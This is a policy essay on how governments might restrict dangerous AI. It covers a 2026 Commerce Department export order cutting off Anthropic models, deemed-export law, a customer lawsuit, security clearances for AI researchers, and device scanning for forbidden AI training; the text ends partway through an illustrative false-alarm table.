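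According to the Harvard essay, a conversation with Fable probably doesn't meet this definition, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law didn't cover such use.

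The government's best reply is that a rival could copy much of what Fable can do without ever seeing its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it to its models. The essay answers that the regulations don't treat handing over object code as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. And because distillation takes so many questions, the danger would justify limits on heavy automated use much better than a ban on a foreign student with a few questions.

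Rozenshtein offers the government a different theory. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. An answer that helped someone build an attack might therefore be controlled technology, and the user plainly receives it. This theory matches what officials said they feared, but it covers only dangerous answers. Rozenshtein says that to ban all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but no particular outputs. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, but the essay's doubts seem stronger for the order as Lutnick wrote it.

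The deemed export rule would fit a learning algorithm much better than it fits a chatbot. An engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a foreign colleague is exchanging technology in speech, which is what the rule describes. The regulations exempt software that has already spread widely, but not a company's secrets. If advanced AI became cheap to train, Commerce could try to use another such letter to keep a dangerous method from foreign staff, though the courts' treatment of code as speech might limit such an order. Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights alone could shut out researchers whom a company needs to fix the problem, and would make recruiting from abroad very hard.

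### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and didn't sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains that the company is American but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm "existential", saying it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

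Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export and emergency statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also claimed no export classification covers cloud access to a model. The complaint made a free-speech argument as well, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict.

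No court decided any of this, because Legion dropped the case once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). People could challenge Lutnick's letter, unlike the NSA's request. But 18 days is a short time for a lawsuit, and no ruling prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter.

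On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the law on emerging technology requires, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond, and who could decide to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax the order.

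### What checking every user would take

The order barred people because of their nationality, regardless of their conduct, so an American criminal could lawfully have used Fable but a French nurse could not. A student on a visa would have lost access while classmates with American passports kept it. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access to them. In an open letter quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, security experts protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

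Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. To obey the order and keep serving Americans, the company would have had to check the legal status of every user. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a payment card shows who pays, but neither shows citizenship. A passport wouldn't always be enough either. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* says the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or certain protected people, including refugees. Someone with a Chinese passport and a green card may use a controlled model, so the company would also have had to ask for immigration papers.

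The checks would also spread beyond Anthropic's direct customers. Many businesses build its models into their own products and send requests to them automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for such businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a foreign employee, contractor or affiliate who uses a model indirectly could trigger the deemed export rule. It advises companies to identify which foreign nationals can reach the model and through which tools, and to record when they cut off access. An employer would then hold a list of its staff sorted by nationality, which would tempt it to keep foreigners off projects that might one day need a controlled model.

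Individual users would mainly lose anonymity. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. With nationality checks, it or a contractor would also hold copies of passports and immigration papers, and could connect them with what each person had asked about an illness, a divorce or an asylum claim. Officials could demand some of these records, so people with insecure immigration status would have the most reason to avoid the models, even if they were legally allowed to use them.

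Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so even a low error rate would affect many of them. A check that wrongly rejected 1% of 100 million lawful users would shut out a million people. The people Commerce most wanted to stop would be the most likely to get through, because a foreign intelligence service can use borrowed or bought accounts, as cloud customers can to evade identity checks.

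### Emergency measure or unreviewed power

The case for the order is that a government trying to prevent irreversible harm may reasonably act before it is certain, as Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The administration says that a company both sides trusted had warned it, and that it tried persuasion before issuing the order. It then relaxed the order within two weeks and dropped it once Anthropic had a better filter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which counts against the claim that only Anthropic came under pressure.

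The case for the order depends largely on whether a model must offer a capability that others lack before the government may restrict it. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit as Fable, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little from an adversary. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that result, though it also says that Commerce's testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. Hoefer points out that none of this matters to an official who thinks a dangerous capability is reason enough for control. That approach would be easier to administer, because nobody would have to compare one model with the rest, but it could cover nearly every advanced model.

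Critics suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, called the Pentagon's sanctions unconstitutional retaliation, but left open whether the export order was also retaliation or just a misguided security measure.

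Courts have split over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found them illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a separate case, an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and the company has asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither case was about the Commerce Department's motives, and the evidence that it acted out of spite is circumstantial.

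The retaliation charge is hard to settle because the procedure left little to examine. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, but Lutnick's letter included none of it. An official acting in good faith could have sent the same letter as one who was retaliating. The order was short-lived, which supports the view that it was an emergency measure, but it had no expiry date or stated conditions for lifting it, so the decision to end it was Lutnick's.

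The power also affects companies that never receive a letter. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government their models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company didn't volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". A developer who hears that will probably volunteer, so there will be no order for a court to review.

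Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and of proportionate remedies. Anthropic says it would accept government power to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process fair and open. Under such a law, officials could have shown the company the Amazon report and set a deadline for fixing the fault. The eventual fix, a filter on one kind of request, applies to users of every nationality.

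## Security clearances for AI researchers

The June order excluded people solely because of their nationality. A security clearance also starts with nationality, since the government normally clears only US citizens, but officials then investigate each person. Proposals to vet AI researchers, including the clearances the NSA is considering for cryptography work, would apply a system designed for people who handle government secrets to people who make their own discoveries.

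### From sponsor to decision

Applicants for a security clearance need a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for a job that involves classified information, usually at the Secret or Top Secret level.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which is more than 100 pages long. Applicants list ten years of homes and jobs, and seven years of foreign travel, close foreign contacts, illegal drug use and financial trouble. They also give details of their relatives, arrests and parts of their mental-health history. Lying on the form is a federal crime. The government has begun to replace the SF-86 and two similar forms with a single questionnaire, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

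Investigators check fingerprints, police files and credit reports. For a Top Secret clearance they usually also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, such as neighbours and former spouses. Some intelligence agencies add a lie-detector test. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's background investigations.

An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 national guidelines, which cover matters such as debt, drugs, criminal conduct and foreign influence. A problem in one of these areas doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* explains that adjudicators consider how serious and how recent the problem was, and whether the person has changed. But unlike a criminal court, which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, adjudicators resolve any remaining doubt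 in favour of national security.

Officials keep checking people after clearing them. They used to reinvestigate every few years, but in the early 2020s they largely switched to continuous vetting, in which computers search public and government records and alert officials to anything worrying. An alert can hold up someone's career even if officials later find no problem. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports that an open alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract, and that employers can't reliably predict when it will be resolved.

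A contractor's employee who faces denial gets a written Statement of Reasons and has 20 days to answer it. The employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal. ClearanceJobs' *Top reasons for security clearance denial in 2021* (2022) counted 462 Defense Department cases in 2021 in which applicants contested a denial. Applicants won 127, just over a quarter.

### How many, how long and how often denied

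About 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or for sensitive government jobs in October 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by GAO, Congress's auditors. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that about 4.18 million employees and contractors are under continuous vetting and that the agency made about 723,000 decisions in fiscal 2025.

In mid-2026, defence contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. More than half of each wait came after the investigators had finished. Many people start work sooner, because an agency can let them begin after a quick preliminary check. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of all workers going through vetting start this way,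 though only around half of agencies supplied data.

Nobody publishes a reliable denial rate for security clearances. Jones found that the Defense Department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and denied or revoked clearances in 1,810 of them (0.22%), but many of those cases were not new applications. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which the government named individual agencies, the CIA denied 8.5% of first-time applicants and the FBI 0.1%. The FBI's figure is low partly because the bureau drops some applicants earlier and doesn't count them as denials. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from 2024 and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete.

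Financial problems are the most common reason for denying a clearance. Adjudicators cited them in 378 of 486 contractor denials in 2017, compared with 33 for foreign influence. The pattern would probably be different for AI researchers, since they tend to be well paid and many have parents or siblings abroad.

Seeking mental health treatment is less of a risk to a clearance than some applicants fear. Between 2012 and 2018 the Defense Department took about 2.36 million clearance actions and denied or revoked only 12 clearances for psychological reasons alone, none of them just because someone had sought treatment. Applicants who don't know this may still avoid seeing a therapist, so the clearance process could have a chilling effect on their private lives.

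### What a judge will review

William Greene ran a company that made flight simulators for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy revoked his clearance because of alleged communist associations, many of them through his former wife. Greene lost his job and ended up working as a draftsman for about a quarter of his old salary. He got hearings, but the officials relied on statements from informants whom he could neither see nor question.

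In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene, holding that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's job without letting him confront the witnesses against him. The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure if it were clearly authorised. President Eisenhower responded the next year with an executive order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and a right to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for some confidential informants.

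*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limited outside review of clearance denials. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job when the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but couldn't decide whether he was a security risk. It said that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that predicting who might leak secrets is a job for the executive branch unless Congress says otherwise.

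Lower courts have also applied *Egan* to lawsuits, often including job discrimination claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, also decided in 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims, and judges still disagree about how broadly that exception applies. An AI researcher who thought an adjudicator had treated relatives in Shanghai as proof of disloyalty could therefore file an administrative appeal but might never get a judge to consider whether the decision was right.

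The researcher would have a better case if the government required clearances for private research. *Egan* rests on the government's control over its own secrets, which nobody is entitled to see. A clearance required for anyone developing learning algorithms would work more like a professional licence, and courts do review the reasons for refusing those. In *Greene*, the Court treated the freedom to follow a chosen profession without unreasonable government interference as part of the liberty that due process protects. The government would reply that dangerous AI research is as sensitive as any classified document. A court might accept that as a reason to require vetting without deferring to the government almost entirely on who fails it, as the Court did in *Egan*.

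### Background checks and stolen files

The Supreme Court has been equally reluctant to limit the questions investigators ask. *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) concerned 28 contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. None of them did classified work. Under a new policy, they had to disclose recent drug use and any treatment for it. Investigators also sent their references open-ended questions about the employees' honesty, finances and mental stability.

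The Court unanimously upheld the checks. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some right to keep personal information private, and found the questions reasonable for an employer to ask. It also relied on the Privacy Act, which limits who the government can share the answers with.

Four years later, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people. Around 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly spouses and partners whom applicants had listed. The hackers also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials suspected China, and the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from Beijing as a precaution.

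The Privacy Act couldn't help once the files were stolen. The government later paid $63 million to settle lawsuits, but nobody can change a fingerprint or take back what a foreign spy agency has learned about their gambling debts. Vetting files on every leading AI researcher would be especially useful to such an agency, because they would show whom to approach and how. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

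### What clearing the AI workforce would involve

There is no official count of machine-learning researchers, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 40,000 computer and information research scientists and 250,000 data scientists in the United States in 2024. Neither group matches the people who could develop a dangerous learning algorithm, but 40,000 is a reasonable estimate of how many people a narrow clearance scheme would cover, and 250,000 is reasonable for a broad one.

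The foreign-born share matters more than the total. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also reports that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other top AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Many immigrants become citizens and could then apply for a clearance, so the table assumes that a third of the foreign-born researchers in the narrow group and half of those in the broad group are citizens.

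The waiting times are the 2026 averages. The costs per case are assumptions close to what DCSA has charged other agencies in recent years.

| | Narrow scheme | Broad scheme |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| Foreign-born (assumed) | 60% | 30% |
| Non-citizens, excluded outright | 16,000 | 37,500 |
| Citizens to investigate | 24,000 | 212,500 |
| Clearance level | Top Secret | Secret |
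| Cost per case (assumed) | $6,000 | $500 |
| Total cost of investigations | $144 million | $106 million |
| Average wait | 243 days | 197 days |
| Total time spent waiting | 16,000 person-years | 115,000 person-years |

The investigations would cost very little by the AI industry's standards. Capacity would be a problem only for the broad scheme, which would add 29% to the number of decisions the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) made in fiscal 2025. The delay would cost more than the investigations unless most researchers could start work after a preliminary check.

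The exclusion of non-citizens is by far the largest burden. The narrow scheme would bar about 16,000 of them from applying, while it would reject about 50 citizens at the Defense Department's rejection rate of 0.22%, or about 2,000 at the CIA's 8.5%. The 16,000 figure assumes that a third of foreign-born researchers have become citizens. If half had, the scheme would still exclude 12,000 people. The government occasionally gives a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to classified information, but never on anything like this scale.

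A clearance requirement would be harsher than the June order in one respect, because it would exclude permanent residents, whom the deemed export rule exempts. Someone who has lived in California on a green card for four years could use a controlled model but not help build one. The requirement would also exclude people without a sponsor, such as independent researchers and founders of very small companies, whatever their citizenship.

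The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which argues that the government should be able to call on outside experts in a crisis, warns that rules on past drug use could disqualify or discourage people, especially in Silicon Valley. It recommends considering fewer years of past drug use and granting more waivers. It also treats the citizenship rule as a serious obstacle, because it would exclude a large share of the AI experts in the country.

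### Who bears the suspicion

The strongest evidence that security measures affect some scientists more than others comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to fight economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with concealing Chinese funding or positions on grant and tax forms.

In late 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 148 defendants and found that 130, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage. About 40 of the 148 had pleaded guilty or been convicted by then. This conviction rate understates how strong the cases were, since many were unfinished and some defendants were out of reach in China. The programme also had successes, including the conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine technology.

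Prosecutors did much worse in the cases against academics. They dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher in Tennessee, who had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, it said it had found no racial bias in its decisions but acknowledged that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

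In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect on people who were never charged. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to do research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them.

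These numbers probably overstate the harm somewhat. Scientists chose whether to answer, so the most worried may have been the most likely to respond. The survey also took place during a pandemic in which Asian Americans faced widespread hostility, and not everyone who thinks about leaving does so. But the researchers also examined affiliations on millions of scientific papers and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China. That rise began before 2018, so the initiative can't explain all of it. Even so, the survey is good evidence of a chilling effect, because most respondents were not under investigation and were giving up lawful work.

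In January 2026, eleven senators led by Tom Cotton went further and asked for a ban on Chinese nationals at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, where much of the research is unclassified. According to MeriTalk, a technology news site, the senators alleged in their letter that Chinese nationals would "turn everything they know over to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

In June, the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) released a follow-up letter with the department's figures for fiscal 2025. Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits and held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. The letter's main argument is that Chinese law requires all citizens, wherever they live, to help the country's intelligence services on demand.

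The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill known as the GATE Act, would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the national laboratories' premises, information and technology. It exempts permanent residents but applies to people the laboratories have already approved. The energy secretary could grant a waiver after consulting counterintelligence officials and would then have to explain it to Congress. The bill gives excluded scientists no right to reasons, a hearing or an appeal. Its sponsors said in June that Democrats were blocking it in committee. In August, the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported on a House version.

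The senators are right that a foreign government can put pressure on a loyal scientist, for instance through family at home. The clearance guidelines already cover foreign influence for this reason, but adjudicators examine whether a particular person has such ties and how strong they are. The bill would exclude people based on citizenship alone, so it would bar a Chinese dissident but admit an American with large debts to a Chinese company.

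### Stolen secrets and lighter checks

The case for some vetting is strong, because a single employee could steal a model or an efficient training method. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In 2022 Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing secrets from the company's self-driving car project.

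The Ding case also shows the limits of checking people when they are hired. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so a background investigation when he joined would probably have found nothing. A citizenship rule would have kept him out, along with thousands of innocent colleagues. Tighter limits on who could copy files would have addressed the theft directly. A clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

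Just Security proposes that companies match background checks to the harm an employee could do. For most staff, companies would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about their ties to certain countries. The few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a government investigation. Defence contractors already work this way under arms-export rules that treat conduct and contacts, rather than nationality alone, as signs of risk.

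This plan would exclude far fewer people than a clearance requirement. If 5% of the 40,000 researchers could reach model weights, as in the narrow scheme, 2,000 would face the most intrusive questions and the other 38,000 would keep most of their privacy. Some Chinese nationals would still need an export licence for controlled work, and companies might have to keep them away from certain weapons tests, but they could otherwise stay in their jobs.

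Due process is the weak point, because the Constitution doesn't restrict private employers and employees depend on ordinary employment law. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose this, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Just Security reports testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because investigators don't want to show a suspected spy what they know. It suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, and that Congress could override some of the state rules. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already directs agencies to help AI companies with vetting.

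An engineer could then lose access, and probably a job, because of evidence that neither the engineer nor the employer had seen. Much the same happened to William Greene. Congress could prevent this by requiring a summary of the reasons and an appeal to someone outside both the company and the agency that made the recommendation. The government could still withhold an informant's name, as it can in a contractor's clearance hearing.

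Either kind of vetting works only while the dangerous knowledge stays inside organisations that can screen their staff. A group of friends with ten H100s and a leaked algorithm could do the work Byrnes describes, and they would have no employer to sponsor or investigate them. A government could make it a crime for them to work without a clearance, but to enforce that law it would have to find out what they were running on their own computers.

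## Scanning private devices for forbidden activity

The best-known argument for monitoring everyone comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about threats to human survival. He starts from a worry similar to Byrnes's, that a technology could become cheap enough for any small group to cause a catastrophe with it.

### Bostrom's freedom tag

Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, imagines a history in which anyone could build an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could ban such common ingredients, and among billions of people a few would want to destroy a city. Bostrom hypothesises that technology, if it keeps advancing, will eventually produce something about this dangerous. Civilisation would then almost certainly be devastated unless states had become much better at stopping individuals in advance and at cooperating with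 one another.

Bostrom illustrates what stopping individuals might require with a "freedom tag" that everybody would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send encrypted video and sound to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If the software found something suspicious, it would pass the feed to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send the police. The system would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation needed them. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

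Bostrom stops short of recommending this. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of what else a government could do with such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on everyone else, and make people guarded and bland because everything they said would be on record. Even if its builders never meant to abuse it, a later government could. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate.

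Bostrom concludes that protection from such technologies is a considerable reason to want this kind of surveillance, but that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. A reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay criticising the proposal, objected that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself. The author agreed that Bostrom argues for surveillance only "pro tanto", as one consideration to weigh against others.

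The tag would also be a poor way to find forbidden AI work. A camera can catch someone mixing chemicals, but someone typing a dangerous learning algorithm looks like someone typing anything else. A government worried about AI would want to scan the files on people's computers. Scanning is less intrusive than a camera in every bedroom, although a laptop may hold ten years of letters and notes that no camera would have recorded.

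### Matching photos on a phone

Nobody has built Bostrom's system, but companies and governments have tried to introduce device scanning for child sexual abuse images. Many online services already look for these images on their own servers. They can't do this when messages are end-to-end encrypted, because only the sender and recipient can read them. A scanner on the phone can check images before the phone encrypts them.

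The usual method relies on a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from an image. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes from images that people have verified as illegal. The scanner computes the hash of each picture on the device and reports any that match the database. These hashes are designed to match even after small changes to an image, such as resizing. To find new images, or adults grooming children, a company needs a classifier, which is software that learns from examples and guesses whether new material resembles them.

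In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos this way before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would attach an encrypted record of each comparison to the upload. Apple could read the records only after an account had about 30 matches, and an employee would then review the images before reporting anyone. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Users could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud photo backup, as OODA Loop's *Renowned encryption experts sound the alarm on client side scanning CSS* notes.

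Apple's plan was about as careful as device scanning gets, and it still failed. Within weeks, programmers had extracted the hashing software from iPhones and made unrelated images with identical hashes. Civil liberties groups feared that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple promised to refuse, but it postponed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the plan in December 2022. The following year its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision in a letter to a child-safety group, writing that scanning everyone's stored files would give data thieves new ways in and that searching for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

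### "Bugs in Our Pockets"

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives much the same reasons as Neuenschwander. Its 14 authors include some of the inventors of modern cryptography, as well as Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in the Clipper Chip.

Their main objection is that a scanner on a device can search even what people have never shared with anyone, whereas a wiretap captures what they send. They regard scanning as bulk surveillance because it runs on everybody's device, even if software does the looking and reports only matches. Apple limited its search to photos being uploaded to iCloud, but that limit was a policy choice that an update could remove.

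They also object that users can't check the list of banned images. Nobody may publish a database of abuse images, and hashes don't reveal the images they represent, so a government could add a political cartoon without the phone's owner knowing. Landau (2021), in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a co-author's summary, warns that little prevents a government from repurposing these systems. Pressure to scan for more had already begun. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs in our pockets?* (2021), a post by another co-author, Apple and the FBI had talked about still images, while the EU was also discussing videos and text.

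Finally, they doubt that scanning works against people who try to beat it. An offender who has a copy of the scanner can alter an image until it no longer matches. Someone else could send an innocent person harmless-looking pictures that trigger a match. Any software with access to everyone's private files is also a target for hackers.

Apple's design would have made secret additions to the list harder, because two child-safety organisations in different countries had to supply the same hash before it was added. But such a safeguard works only while the company and its government want to keep it.

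### The EU changes its mind

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to search private messages for abuse material, a plan critics named "Chat Control". According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the plan included scanning devices to reach end-to-end encrypted messages. A temporary 2021 law already let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily.

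The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages in November 2023. It would accept scanning orders only with a judicial authority's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort. The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took two more years to agree on a position. Denmark tried to revive mandatory scanning in 2025 but gave up that autumn after Germany and others objected (Pingen, 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). In November the Council proposed making voluntary scanning permanent instead. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) complained that the proposal would reward or penalise companies depending on whether they volunteered.

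Meanwhile, the temporary law was about to expire. Parliament offered to extend it only to August 2027, and to allow searches for new images or grooming only after someone had reported a case, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Talks failed on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the law lapsed on 3 April.

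In July the EU reinstated its interim rules on voluntary message scanning until April 2028. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records that Parliament had added an exemption for messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because a device scanner reads a message before the phone encrypts it. The governments accepted the exemption but said it didn't commit them on the permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

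By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, but they were still divided over everything else. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) describes a choice between the Council's proposal to let companies voluntarily scan all users and Parliament's proposal to make them scan suspects. At least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming as well as known images, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

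Then Ireland, chairing the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow device scanning after all, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December Reuter thought a deal by that date was far from certain.

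Supporters of scanning have a serious case because it helps police find and rescue children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection group, describes the matching of known images as effective and already in use. But more than four years of negotiation had not produced an EU law requiring device scanning, even for material that almost everyone condemns. A government that wanted to scan for AI research would start with much less public support. A ban on device scanning may also be fragile, since governments reopened the subject within six months of accepting one.

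### What a scanner for AI training would have to see

Finding AI training is technically harder than finding abuse images. The same illegal photograph can circulate for years, so once one person has verified it, every scanner can look for it. A forbidden training run produces new weights, so there is no list to match them against.

A scanner could start by recording how hard a device's graphics card works and for how long. Heavy use could be a sign of AI training, but it could also come from rendering, scientific work or a demanding game. Duration is a better clue, because people rarely play a game for weeks without a break. But rendering and scientific work can also take weeks, and a developer can split a training run into shorter sessions by saving its progress and resuming later.

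A more intrusive scanner would inspect the running program and could probably distinguish training an AI model from running a game. But it would also flag students doing coursework, biologists analysing cells and hobbyists adapting a small language model. To separate their work from a forbidden project, it would have to read the code, and probably the data, and infer what the person was trying to build. Making the scanner more accurate would therefore expose more of the unpublished research that academic freedom protects.

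A hash of forbidden source code would be as easy to evade as a ban on its exact text. A classifier would need examples of the forbidden method to learn from, and there are none for the algorithm Byrnes expects because nobody has invented it. If somebody did invent it and a classifier were installed on every computer, people could extract the classifier, as programmers extracted Apple's hashing software from the iPhone, and use it to help reconstruct the algorithm.

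The people most worth catching could also avoid the scanner by using an old computer or one with an operating system they had modified. To prevent this, a government would have to ban computers whose owners can decide what runs on them. That would affect every programmer in the country, and the scanner would still miss hidden machines.

### Four hundred thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate scanner would mostly accuse innocent people, because offenders would be rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The table compares two places where a government might use it. All the numbers are illustrative.

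| | Home devices | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 400 million | 2,000 |
| Offenders | 100 | 10 |
| Offenders caught | 99 | about 10 |
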